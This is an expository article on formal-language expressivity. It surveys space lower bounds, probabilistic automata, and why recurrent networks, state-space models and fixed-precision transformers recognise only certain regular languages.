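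The obstacle is that the machine can't measure off the right amount of memory. Ranjan and colleagues show this with a machine whose work tape comes with log log n cells already marked off. It recognises a^n b^n by comparing the numbers of a's and b's modulo every prime that fits into those cells. If the two numbers differ, they leave different remainders for some small prime. For instance, any two different numbers below 6,469,693,230, the product of the primes up to 29, leave different remainders for at least one of those primes. An ordinary machine can run the same test, but it can't tell when it has tried enough primes. In the counter language, the machine can tell from each block how long the next one may be, and it needs no other measure.

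### Machines that read their input once

A machine that reads the counter language only once has to remember bin(i) to check bin(i + 1), which takes about log k bits. The two-way machine avoids this because its head can go back. The head's position on the input can hold up to log n bits of information, which the definition of space doesn't count. In one pass the position doesn't help, because the head can only move forward. So for a model that reads each token once and keeps only a state, the relevant threshold is the one that follows from distinguishable prefixes, about log n bits, rather than log log n.

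A machine that only has to be right on strings of length up to n needs to tell two prefixes apart only if some continuation puts exactly one of them in the language without making either string longer than n. Tadaki, Yamakami and Lin (2003), in *Theory of One Tape Linear Time Turing Machines*, call such prefixes n-dissimilar. A one-pass machine must be in a different state after each prefix in a mutually n-dissimilar set. They also combine results of Richard Karp with results of Janis Kaneps and Rusins Freivalds to give a criterion for regularity. A language is regular if and only if, for all but finitely many n, every such set has at most n/2 + 1 members.

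Karp (1967) proved the corresponding bound on states in *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines*. For a given language, let A(n) be the number of states in the smallest DFA that correctly decides membership for every string of length up to n. If the language is not regular, then A(n) ≥ (n + 3)/2 for infinitely many n. Shallit (2000) states Karp's theorem in this exact form in *Automaticity and Rationality* and calls A(n) the automaticity of the language.

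The proof uses a fact that goes back to Edward Moore. If two DFAs with p and q states disagree on some string, they disagree on one of length at most p + q − 2. For each k, the p + q states can be sorted into classes, with two states in the same class if no continuation of length at most k distinguishes them. For k = 0 there are two classes, the accepting and the non-accepting states. Each time k goes up by one, either some class splits or no class ever splits again. There can't be more classes than states, so all splitting is over by k = p + q − 2.

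For a non-regular language, A(n) grows without limit, since otherwise one fixed DFA would be right at every length. So A(n) > A(n − 1) for infinitely many n. For any such n, the smallest DFAs for lengths n − 1 and n agree on all strings up to length n − 1, because both are right there. They disagree on some string of length n, because otherwise the first would also work for length n, with fewer states. The shortest string on which they disagree therefore has length n, so n ≤ A(n) + A(n − 1) − 2. Since A(n − 1) ≤ A(n) − 1, we get n ≤ 2A(n) − 3, which is the bound.

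A one-pass machine that uses at most log₂ n − 1 bits at every large length n has at most n/2 states, so the language it recognises is regular. A machine for a nonregular language needs at least (n + 3)/2 states at infinitely many lengths. If one million is one of those lengths, the machine needs at least 500,002 states, or 19 bits. Shallit notes that neither constant in (n + 3)/2 can be improved. A plain counter comes within about one bit of this minimum, since the language of strings with equally many 0s and 1s has an automaticity of exactly n + 1.

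The bound holds only for infinitely many lengths, and a small machine may be enough for the lengths between them. Consider the strings of a's whose length is 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each number is two to the power of the one before. A DFA with 18 states that counts to 16 and rejects anything longer is correct on all strings up to length 65,535. By Moore's fact, a DFA that is correct on all strings up to length 65,536 needs at least 65,520 states. The language isn't regular, but testing the 18-state machine on every string up to length 65,535 would find no error.

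A(n) allows a different automaton for every n, so Karp's theorem also covers scaling families, which use larger models for longer inputs. A one-pass scaling family whose memory grows more slowly than log n recognises only regular languages. Memory proportional to log n is enough for a counter, so models whose precision grows at that rate can recognise some non-regular languages.

### Coin flips in a single pass

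Language models usually choose their tokens at random, while the machines described so far are deterministic or nondeterministic. *Probabilistic Automata* (Rabin, 1963) studies finite automata in which the current state and input symbol determine a fixed probability of moving to each state. For each string x, the automaton has a probability p(x) of finishing in an accepting state. Its language is the set of strings for which p(x) is greater than a chosen cut-point λ.

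Without a further condition, two states are enough to recognize some nonregular languages. In Rabin's example, a 1 moves the automaton from the rejecting to the accepting state with probability 1/2, a 0 moves it back with probability 1/2, and otherwise it stays where it is. Each symbol changes the probability of being in the accepting state from p to (p + symbol)/2. On the string 011, p becomes 0, 1/2 and 3/4. After any string x, the binary digits of p after the point are x written backwards. Every cut-point between 0 and 1 therefore gives a different language. There are uncountably many cut-points but only countably many regular languages, so some cut-point must give a nonregular language. Rabin adds that such a cut-point is always irrational for this automaton, so the extra power comes from the cut-point's infinitely many digits.

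This kind of recognition has little practical use. To find out whether p(x) is above λ, one can run the automaton many times and count how often it accepts. The closer p(x) is to λ, the more runs are needed for a reliable answer, and in the example p(x) can be arbitrarily close to λ. Rabin therefore required the cut-point to be isolated, meaning that for some fixed δ > 0, every p(x) is at least δ away from λ. For example, an automaton that accepts strings in the language with probability at least 3/4, and all others with probability at most 1/4, has an isolated cut-point with λ = 1/2 and δ = 1/4. Rabin proved that any language recognized with an isolated cut-point is regular.

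The proof again counts distinguishable prefixes. After a prefix x, the automaton has some probability of being in each of its n states, and these probabilities add up to one. If a continuation distinguishes x from y, the acceptance probabilities of the two longer strings are on opposite sides of λ and at least 2δ apart. The continuation acts on both lists of probabilities in the same way, so the differences between their entries must add up to at least 2δ. With two states, the probability of the first state determines the list, so each list is a point between 0 and 1, and distinguishable prefixes give points at least δ apart. For δ = 1/4, at most five such points fit. With n states, Rabin surrounds each list with a small region, shows that these regions don't overlap, and compares their volume with the volume of the space that contains them. If there is one accepting state, the number of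 classes is at most (1 + 1/δ)^(n − 1). For ten states and δ = 1/4, this bound is 5^9, or 1,953,125.

Rabin's bound also applies when the memory of a probabilistic one-pass machine grows with the input. A machine with s bits has 2^s states, so the number of prefixes it can distinguish is at most roughly exponential in 2^s. A non-regular language has more than n/2 + 1 mutually n-dissimilar prefixes for infinitely many n, so s must reach about log log n. Kaneps and Freivalds proved this threshold in *Minimal nontrivial space complexity of probabilistic one-way turing machines* (1990). It is lower than the log n that a deterministic one-pass machine needs, so randomness may save memory when the memory can grow, but with constant memory it adds no languages in a single pass.

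### Freivalds's method for a^n b^n

A constant-memory machine can recognise some non-regular languages if it may both flip coins and re-read its input. Freivalds proved in 1981 that a two-way probabilistic automaton can recognise a^n b^n with a small probability of error. *The Unbounded Power Of Randomness* (Lipton, 2009) describes the method.

1. The machine checks that no a comes after a b. It accepts the empty string at once.
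2. It checks that i and j leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000, and rejects if they don't. From here on, i and j are either equal or at least 1,000 apart.
3. It sweeps over the input again and again, and flips a fair coin for every symbol. If all the coins for the a's come up heads and at least one coin for the b's comes up tails, the a's win the sweep. In the opposite case the b's win. All other sweeps have no winner.
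4. It counts the wins of each side. When one side has 100 wins, the machine accepts if the other side has won at least once, and rejects if it hasn't.

The coins for the a's all come up heads with probability 2^−i, and those for the b's with probability 2^−j. If i = j, each side is equally likely to win any sweep that has a winner. The machine is then wrong only if one side wins the first 100 such sweeps, which has probability 2^−99. If j is larger than i by at least 1,000, the b's win at most one in 2^1,000 of the sweeps that have a winner. The machine is then wrong only if the b's win at least one of the first 100, which has probability at most 100 × 2^−1,000.

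Step 2 is needed when i and j are close but unequal. Without it, if j were i + 1, the a's would win about two sweeps for each one the b's won, so both sides would almost certainly have wins by the end and the machine would wrongly accept.

The memory holds two remainders, two scores up to 100, and a note of whether each side has had a tail in the current sweep. None of this grows with the input. The machine never stores i or j, which affect only how often each side wins. It compares these frequencies by repeating the sweeps.

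Lecture notes by Gümüş (2018), *CMPE 598*, give a version of the method that doesn't use remainders. To keep the error below ε, the machine sets x = ε²/2 and chooses one of three paths at random for each sweep. On the first path, it continues past each symbol with probability x and otherwise starts again, accepting if it reaches the end. On the second, it continues past each a with probability x² and otherwise starts again, but always continues past b's. At the end, it rejects with probability ε/2 and otherwise starts again. The third path is the same with a and b exchanged. In one sweep, the probability of rejecting divided by the probability of accepting is (ε/2)(x^(i−j) + x^(j−i)). This equals ε if i = j. If i and j differ, one of the two powers is at least 1/x, so the ratio is at least 1/ε. Reducing ε changes the probabilities but not the number of states.

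### The time it takes

Freivalds's machine is extremely slow. With 50 a's and 50 b's, about one sweep in 2^49 has a winner, and the machine needs at least 100 winners. At a billion symbols per second, that would take more than 170 years on average. The expected time is exponential in n. According to *Lower Bounds on the Running Time of Two-Way Quantum Finite Automata* (Remscrim, 2021), Albert Greenberg and Alan Weiss proved that every two-way probabilistic automaton that recognizes a^n b^n with bounded error needs exponential expected time.

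In 1990, Cynthia Dwork and Larry Stockmeyer proved that if a two-way probabilistic automaton recognises a non-regular language with an error probability bounded below one half, then its expected running time is at least 2^(n^b) for some constant b > 0 and infinitely many input lengths n. Such automata therefore recognise only regular languages when they run in polynomial expected time.

We can see why by replacing the entries in Shepherdson's tables with probabilities. For a prefix x, the table gives the probability that the head, after entering x in state q, leaves it in state p. These probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the tables no longer give a finite automaton directly. But if the machine's expected running time is T, events with a probability far below 1/T almost never happen, and we can treat their entries as zero. The remaining entries can be approximate, because changing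 each of them by a small factor changes the probability of acceptance by a factor that depends only on the number of states. If we round these entries to powers of a fixed small factor, each has about log T possible values. The number of distinguishable tables is therefore at most a fixed power of log T, where the power depends on the number of states.

Mutually n-dissimilar prefixes need different tables, and a non-regular language has a set of more than n/2 such prefixes for infinitely many n. Some power of log T must therefore be larger than n/2, which gives the bound. If T is polynomial in n, then log T is proportional to log n, and any fixed power of log n grows more slowly than n/2. Shallit points out that the measure Dwork and Stockmeyer used, which they called "nonregularity", is automaticity. Karp's theorem about one-pass machines thus also limits machines that re-read their input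 and make random choices.

The exponential running time also means exponentially many coin flips. *Finite state verifiers with constant randomness* (2012) shows that polynomially many random bits don't help a constant-memory machine recognise more languages. A system with constant working memory that samples its output, re-reads its input and answers in polynomial time is therefore still limited to regular languages if its error probability is bounded below one half.

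Remscrim cites a proof that two-way probabilistic automata can't recognise palindromes with bounded error, however long they run. A deterministic machine with log n space can recognise them by comparing the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on.

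## Recurrent networks with fixed numerical precision

A machine that reads its input once and keeps m bits is a DFA with at most 2^m states. A recurrent network that stores its state as D k-bit numbers keeps kD bits, so it is a DFA with at most 2^(kD) states. Its accepting states are those for which the output layer produces a yes.

D is the total number of values the network carries forward in all its layers. An LSTM layer of width 10 carries two vectors of 10 numbers each. At 32 bits per number, that is 640 bits of memory, which allows at most 2^640 states. The argument doesn't depend on the update formula, so it applies to every network that carries a fixed number of fixed-precision values.

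A network that generates text before it answers also recognizes a regular language, and its automaton has at most 2^(kD) states, however long the network writes. Once the input ends, everything the network does depends only on the state it has reached and, if it samples, on its random choices. Two inputs that lead to the same state therefore lead to the same answer or, with sampling, to the same probability of each answer.

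The bound holds only if the state and the token determine the next state exactly, which real hardware does not guarantee. Computers round after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24, so (1 + 2^24) − 2^24 gives 0, but 1 + (2^24 − 2^24) gives 1. Compilers and chips may reorder additions for speed, sometimes differently from one run to the next. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) therefore requires a fixed order within each update and each update to finish before the next begins. If the order varies at random with fixed probabilities, the network is a probabilistic automaton, and Rabin's theorem on isolated cut-points applies.

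### Building a network from an automaton

McCulloch and Pitts's neurons output 1 if their total input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so k = 1 and a network of D neurons has 2^D states. Kleene proved that finite automata recognise exactly the languages that regular expressions describe, and in 1954 Minsky showed how to construct a network for any finite automaton. *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata* (Svete and Cotterell, 2023) presents Minsky's construction in modern notation.

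The network has one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. After each step, exactly one unit is on, namely the one for the current state and the symbol just read. When the next symbol arrives, the unit for the pair (q, a) receives a 1 from the old state if reading a there leads to q. It receives another 1 from the input if the new symbol is a and some transition on a leads to q. A constant of −1 is then added, so the total is positive only if both signals arrive. In the parity automaton with states s and t, suppose the network is in state s and reads a 1:

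| Unit | From the old state | From the input | Total after −1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (s, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (s, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (t, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Only (t, 1) switches on, so the network has moved to state t. The totals are always −1, 0 or 1, so ReLU, the function max(0, x) common in current networks, gives the same outputs as a threshold. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (2024) notes that smooth sigmoid units also behave like thresholds if their inputs stay far enough from zero. Setting the gates of an LSTM to constants turns it into a simple recurrent network, so LSTMs can recognise every regular language too. At fixed precision, all these types of network can recognise exactly the regular languages.

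Minsky's network needs far more units than the bound of 2^D states suggests. For an automaton with 10,000 states and two symbols, it uses 20,000 units, although 14 bits are enough to number the states. Piotr Indyk showed in 1995 that the number of units need only grow with the square root of the number of states, and that some automata require this many. A network of D units has only about D² weights, too few to describe an arbitrary transition table with 2^D rows.

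### A stack in the digits of one number

Siegelmann and Sontag obtained Turing-completeness by letting k grow without limit. Their network keeps a whole stack of bits in one number g between 0 and 1. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for a 0 on the stack and the digit 3 for a 1, with the top of the stack first. The stack 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64, and the empty stack is g = 0. To operate on the stack, the network needs only multiplication by constants, addition and a function σ that raises negative values to 0 and cuts values above 1 to 1:

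- To push a 0, it replaces g with g/4 + 1/4. To push a 1, it replaces g with g/4 + 3/4.
- To read the top, it computes σ(4g − 2). The result is 1 if the top is 1, because g is then at least 3/4, and 0 if the top is 0, because g is then below 1/2.
- To pop, it replaces g with 4g − 1 if the top was 0 and with 4g − 3 if it was 1.
- To test for an empty stack, it computes σ(4g), which is 0 only if the stack is empty.

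For g = 31/64, reading the top gives σ(−1/16) = 0, and popping it leaves 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4. The digits 0 and 2 never occur on the stack, which leaves gaps between the possible values of g, so a continuous function such as σ can read the top exactly.

Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine. One holds the tape to the left of the head and the other holds the rest, so moving the head means popping a symbol from one stack and pushing it onto the other. Marzouk and de la Higuera note in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) that the number of units grows only linearly with the size of the simulated machine.

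However, the number of bits grows with the tape. A stack of m symbols takes 2m bits after the binary point, and the last is always 1, so none can be left out. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, say that it has room for roughly 15 zeros, but an exact count gives 12. The number for 12 zeros has 23 significant bits, and a 13th zero would require 25. Rounding turns the result back into the number for 12 zeros, so pushing more zeros changes nothing. With 64-bit numbers the limit is 26 symbols.

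The digits of g thus serve as a work tape, and k measures the space used. In *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) classify networks by whether k is constant, proportional to log n or proportional to n, where n is the input length. In Siegelmann and Sontag's network, no function of n bounds k, because the simulated machine may run for any length of time.

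Siegelmann and Sontag's network also needs extra time, because it keeps computing after the input ends. Weiss and colleagues point out that networks for language normally make one update per token, so the number of symbols they can push is at most proportional to the input length. Merrill adds that training is unlikely to find an encoding like Siegelmann and Sontag's, because small changes in the weights would destroy it.

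Unlimited precision also makes networks harder to analyse. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a ReLU network with exact arithmetic is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. At fixed precision, comparing two finite automata can in principle decide such questions, but 2^(kD) states are usually far too many to list.

### Counters in LSTMs

Some machines that can count are more powerful than finite automata but less powerful than Turing machines. Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can use the coordinates of its second vector, the cell state, as counters. At each token, a coordinate c becomes f·c + i·u, where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed change u lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1, c goes up by one when u = 1 and down by one when u = −1. If f = 1 and i = 0, c stays the same. One counter is enough to recognize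 a^n b^n, and two are enough to recognize strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. A fixed number of counters with values up to n holds only on the order of log n bits, which is too few to recognize palindromes of length n, since that takes n/2 bits.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, can't count this way. Its new value is a weighted average of the old value and a proposal between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range, and counting higher would require ever finer fractions. A simple recurrent network with bounded units has the same problem, but one with ReLU units can count by using one coordinate for steps up and another for steps down.

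Weiss and colleagues' definition of finite precision limits only the bits after the binary point, so the integer part can grow. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn make this explicit in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024), which uses the same definition. A counter that reaches n needs about log n bits, so the fixed-precision theorem does not apply to these networks.

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a counter that increases by 1 stops at 2^24 = 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number leaves it unchanged. An LSTM that recognizes a^n b^n by counting up from 0, with gates of exactly 0 or 1, would therefore also accept 16,777,217 a's followed by 16,777,216 b's. The language it accepts is regular, but it matches a^n b^n on every string of up to 33,554,432 symbols. Trained LSTMs fail on much shorter strings, because their gates never quite reach 0 or 1 and the count drifts.

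### Why published results conflict

Different papers prove that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, equivalent to counter machines or equivalent to finite automata. Nowak and colleagues explain that these theorems are all true but assume different arithmetic. They define an arithmetic model as a set of values, a set of operations and a rule for rounding results to values in the set. The main models differ in how much memory a number takes and in whether regrouping the terms of a sum can change its result.

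| Arithmetic | Bits per number | Values out of range | Regrouping changes results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | unlimited | none | no |
| Rational numbers, unbounded integers | can grow with the input | none | no |
| Floating point | fixed | become infinite | yes |
| Signed integers with clamping | fixed | become the largest or smallest value | yes |
| Unsigned integers with wraparound | fixed | start again from 0 | no |

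Many proofs use real numbers and treat rounding as a small error. Nowak and colleagues object that rounding errors can accumulate over strings of any length, and that rounding can also add abilities. For example, work by Merrill and colleagues in 2024 implies that a network without any nonlinear function can't simulate every DFA. But if the network uses signed integers and clamps every result to the range from −127 to 127, it can compute ReLU by subtracting 127 from a value and then adding 127 again. The value −5 becomes −132, which is clamped to −127, and ends at 0, while 5 becomes −122 and returns to 5. Negative values become 0 and positive values are unchanged, as in ReLU, so the network can simulate any DFA.

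### How layers combine

To find out which regular languages a particular design can recognise, Nowak and colleagues study how input strings change its state. Each string defines a map from each state to the state the network reaches after reading the string. These maps form a monoid, and composing any two gives another map in the set. The parity automaton has two maps. Strings with an even number of 1s leave both states unchanged, and strings with an odd number swap them.

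Deep networks have several layers, each with its own state, and the input to an upper layer depends on the state of the layer below. The same token can therefore affect the upper layer differently at different times. Its full effect consists of a map on the lower layer's states and, for each of those states, a map on the upper layer's states. The wreath product of the two layers' monoids is the set of all such combinations. If each layer has two states, 0 and 1, which it can keep or swap, there are 2 × 2² = 8 combinations. In one of them, the lower layer swaps, and the upper layer swaps only if the lower one was in state 1. If every 1 in the input has this effect, the two layers run through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and back to 00 like a binary counter, so together they count modulo 4, although each layer alone counts modulo 2.

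Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that stacked layers of two types can simulate any finite automaton. The first type is the flip-flop, which stores a bit that each input either keeps or overwrites. The second type is the finite simple group, a set of reversible maps that can't be split into smaller ones. The simplest of these groups are counters modulo a prime. A regular language is star-free exactly if a stack of flip-flops can recognize it. A stack can produce a counter modulo a prime only if some single layer already contains one, so it is enough to check what one layer can do under a given arithmetic.

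### State-space models and modular counting

State-space models are recurrent networks that update their state linearly, which allows parallel training. In the common diagonal form, each coordinate z of the state has its own update, z ← az + b. In Mamba, a well-known example, a and b depend on the current token, and a is never negative.

A coordinate updated by x ← ax + b keeps its value when a = 1 and b = 0, and takes the new value b when a = 0, so it can act as a flip-flop. Sarrof and colleagues prove that models with nonnegative multipliers a recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. These models can't recognise parity, because their activations converge on a long run of 1s, while parity changes with every 1.

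Nowak and colleagues give a short proof of the negative part for floating-point numbers. If a isn't negative, the update preserves order, meaning that if z ≤ z′ before the update, the same holds after it. Rounding also preserves order. So if reading a string once raises z, reading it again can't lower z, and neither can any later repetition. Since z has finitely many possible values, it must eventually stop changing. The same happens if the first reading lowers z. Repeating a string therefore never makes the state cycle through several values, as it must in a counter. Clamping also preserves order, so the proof covers clamped integers too.

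*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It translates formulas of a temporal logic that defines exactly the star-free languages into fixed-precision diagonal models, and shows that such models can't recognise the set of strings with an even number of a's. The proof relies on the state settling down when the same input repeats, a property that fails if a multiplier can be −1.

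With unsigned integers that wrap around, a model with nonnegative multipliers can recognise parity. Nowak and colleagues use one 4-bit number that starts at 15. The multiplier is always 1, and each 1 in the input adds 8 while each 0 adds nothing. Since 15 + 8 = 23 wraps around to 7, and 7 + 8 = 15, each 1 switches the number between 15 and 7. The floating-point proof fails here because it depends on updates preserving the order of numbers, and wraparound can make the larger of two numbers the smaller.

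More generally, a p-bit number can count modulo 2^j for any j up to p by adding 2^(p − j) for each 1 in the input. The abstract of Nowak and colleagues' paper lists every even modulus, but their corollary allows only powers of two. The reversible updates x → ax + b (mod 2^p) are those with odd a, and there are 2^(p − 1) · 2^p of them. Since this is a power of two, none of them can have a cycle of length three. These models therefore cannot count modulo 3 or 6 with any number of layers.

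Floating-point networks with negative multipliers recognize the same class of languages as networks with unsigned integers. Multiplying by −1 for each 1 in the input flips a sign and so tracks parity. One floating-point layer can count modulo 2 and two layers can count modulo 4, while unsigned integers can do both in one layer. Neither kind of network can count modulo 3.

### Newer linear recurrent networks

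To count modulo other numbers, a linear network has to mix its coordinates. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) summarises the recent work on this. DeltaNet, one such network, computes a direction k from each token, multiplies the part of its state that lies along k by 1 − β, and leaves the rest unchanged. This factor is never negative if β is between 0 and 1. At β = 2 it is −1, and the update is a reflection. Factors of this kind are called eigenvalues. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues showed in 2025 that linear networks with only positive eigenvalues can't solve parity at finite precision, and that negative eigenvalues remove this obstacle.

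One reflection can swap two coordinates, and several in a row can produce any permutation. Suppose three coordinates stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2, with a 1 marking the current remainder. Swapping the first two coordinates and then the last two moves the 1 from the first place to the third, from the third to the second, and from the second to the first, so repeating this pair of swaps counts modulo 3. Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of such matrices are enough to recognize every regular language. DeltaProduct, by Julien Siems and colleagues, makes several of these updates per token.

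Gated DeltaNet, whose layers alternate with attention layers in the language model Qwen3-Next, keeps β between 0 and 1. Steifer shows that it can still track parity at constant precision if each input bit appears twice, which gives the network two updates per bit.

These changes let linear networks recognise more regular languages, but the bound of 2^(kD) states remains. Steifer illustrates the bound with a task in which the network reads n bits and then a position j, and must combine the j-th bit with the parity of all n. The answers for all positions determine the n bits up to swapping every 0 and 1. The network must therefore have at least 2^(n − 1) reachable states before it sees j, which takes n − 1 bits of memory. A network with less memory can't make up for this by generating text before it answers, because its state no longer holds the missing bits. A hybrid with attention layers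 can answer immediately by looking up the j-th bit.

### Distributions over strings

A language model gives every string a probability instead of accepting or rejecting it. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens and of a final end marker. The corresponding automaton is a probabilistic automaton that generates strings. Each state has a probability for each pair of a symbol and a next state, and a probability of stopping. The automaton is deterministic if the current state and the symbol determine the next state.

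Svete and Cotterell prove that recurrent language models with threshold units define exactly the distributions of deterministic probabilistic automata. A network with D units becomes an automaton with 2^D states, and the output layer supplies the probabilities. Conversely, Minsky's construction turns any such automaton into a network, with an output layer that looks up the probabilities for the current state. The method that reduces the number of units to about the square root of the number of states doesn't carry over, because the number of units must grow in proportion to the number of states when every state has its own unrelated probabilities.

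Nondeterministic finite automata recognise the same languages as deterministic ones, but when their transitions have probabilities, they can generate distributions that deterministic automata can't. Svete and Cotterell give an automaton that generates an a and then enters one of two states with equal probability. One state produces a b with probability 0.9 and ends the string with a c with probability 0.1. In the other state these probabilities are reversed. The string doesn't show which state the automaton is in, but every b makes the first state more likely. The probability that the next symbol is c is 0.5 right after the a, 0.18 after one b and about 0.11 after two. It keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it, so it takes infinitely many values, and a network with finitely many states can't reproduce them all.

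Svete and colleagues show that a ReLU network can reproduce every such distribution if its precision can grow in proportion to the length of the string. For each state of the automaton, the network stores the probability of generating the string so far and ending in that state. At each token, it multiplies these probabilities by fixed fractions, which adds a fixed number of bits. An exact match requires an output function that can assign zero probability. Softmax, the usual choice, gives every token, and therefore every string, a positive probability. Svete and colleagues prove that a network with softmax can still come as close as desired to the distribution, measured by the total absolute difference in probability across all strings.

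This measure gives little weight to long strings, because their total probability is small. A deterministic automaton that lists enough short strings with their probabilities can also come as close as desired to any distribution, even one whose strings form a non-regular language such as a^n b^n. For language models, then, the limits of fixed precision apply to exact probabilities or to behaviour on strings of every length, and a good average fit to typical text doesn't reveal them.

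## Transformers with fixed precision that attend to the whole input

A recurrent network carries a fixed number of bits from one token to the next, so the constant-space theorem applies to it directly. The theorem does not apply to a transformer that attends to all n tokens of its input, even if every number in it has fixed precision. For every token, each layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to compute attention at later positions. With 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits per number, this cache takes about half a megabyte per token, so it grows in proportion to the input. A machine with memory proportional to n can store its whole input, which is enough to recognize a^n b^n, palindromes and many other non-regular languages. Recomputing the vectors instead of storing them would save space, but each layer would still have to keep track of its position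 in the sum over earlier tokens, which takes about log n bits.

Many fixed-precision transformers nevertheless recognise only regular languages, and often only a small subset of them. This limit comes from attention combining the stored vectors into one weighted average, which is then rounded, rather than from the size of the memory.

### Attention as a logic of the past

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, determine exactly which languages one kind of transformer can recognise. All its numbers come from a finite set. It uses ordinary softmax attention with strict masking, so each position attends only to earlier positions and not to itself. It has no positional encoding, so the masking is its only source of information about order. An end marker follows the string, and the model accepts if the number it computes there is positive.

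Every coordinate at every position has one of finitely many values, so statements of the form "this coordinate has the value f here" describe the whole computation. Li and Cotterell show that a small logic can express all of them. Its basic statements name the symbol at the current position, and "and", "or" and "not" combine them. It has one further operator, P: the formula Pφ is true at a position if φ is true at some earlier position. A string belongs to the language of a formula if the formula is true at the end marker. This is linear temporal logic with only the past operator, or past logic for short. The translation goes through the model's operations in turn:

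1. **Calculations at one position.** The embedding, the feedforward network and the product of a query with a key each have finitely many possible inputs. A finite table lists the results, and "and", "or" and "not" can express any finite table.
2. **The softmax denominator.** The weight of an earlier position is exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all earlier positions. The terms of this sum are never negative. In Li and Cotterell's smallest example the only values are 0, 1 and ∞. The sum is then 0 if every term is 0, 1 if exactly one term is 1 and the rest are 0, and ∞ in all other cases. To find it, one only has to count to two. "At least two earlier positions satisfy φ" is P(φ and Pφ), and deeper nesting counts to any fixed threshold.
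3. **The weighted sum.** The values that attention averages may be negative, so the argument about the denominator does not carry over. But the weights add up to about 1, so only a limited number of them can be as large as the smallest positive number in the set. The rest round to zero. A sum with a limited number of terms has finitely many cases, and counting to a threshold is enough again.

In 32-bit arithmetic the smallest positive number is 2^−149, so the limit in step 3 is around 10^45 positions. No real input is that long, but transformers that Li and Cotterell trained still stayed within the predicted class on strings of a few hundred symbols.

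Conversely, every formula of past logic has a transformer that computes it. The construction gives each part of the formula its own coordinate, which is 1 where that part is true and 0 elsewhere. The feedforward network handles the connectives. For instance, max(0, x + y − 1) is "and". To compute Pφ, a head spreads its weight evenly over the earlier positions where φ is true. If there are too many of them, every weight rounds to zero and the head wrongly returns 0. Li and Cotterell repair this with another layer. Suppose that attention can cover only one position before the weights vanish:

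| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pφ as one head computes it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| φ and the row above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P of the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The two P rows joined by "or" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The head fails at positions 4 and 5, where φ has already been true twice. The third row marks only positions where the head still works, so it never has more 1s than attention can cover. A head that attends to those positions therefore always succeeds. The last row is Pφ.

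### Automata that never go back

Past logic defines exactly the languages whose smallest DFA is partially ordered, meaning that it never returns to a state after leaving it. Such a DFA may stay in a state for any number of symbols, but with k states it changes state at most k − 1 times on any input. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* explains this intuitively by the fact that a vector can enter the cache but can never leave it.

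Such an automaton is easy to express as a formula. "The automaton has entered q" means that at some earlier position it was in a state q′ and read a symbol that leads from q′ to q. "The automaton is in q" means that it has entered q and has not entered any state that comes after q. Each formula refers only to states nearer the start, so one can write them in order.

In the other direction, Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with at most K nested P's has the same truth value on u(st)^K v and u(st)^K sv, for any strings u, s, t and v. Suppose the smallest DFA for a language can leave a state q by reading s and return by reading t. If u takes the DFA from its start state to q, then u(st)^K also ends in q, while u(st)^K s ends in another state. Because the DFA is the smallest, some v is accepted from exactly one of these two states, so no formula with at most K nested P's defines the language.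 This holds for every K, so no formula defines it.

The strings over {a, b, c} that contain an a and, somewhere after it, a b form a language inside the class. The formula is P(b and Pa). The automaton waits for an a, then waits for a b, and then accepts whatever follows. A transformer evaluates the formula row by row, here on the string cbacb:

| | c | b | a | c | b | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
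| an a occurs earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b here, and an a earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| such a b occurs earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Attention computes the first and last rows, and a feedforward network computes the middle one. The 1 at the end marker means the model accepts.

Parity is outside the class. Its automaton changes state at the first 1 and changes back at the second. With s and t both equal to 1, the theorem gives the strings 1^(2K) and 1^(2K+1). Every formula of depth K has the same truth value on both, but only the second has an odd number of 1s.

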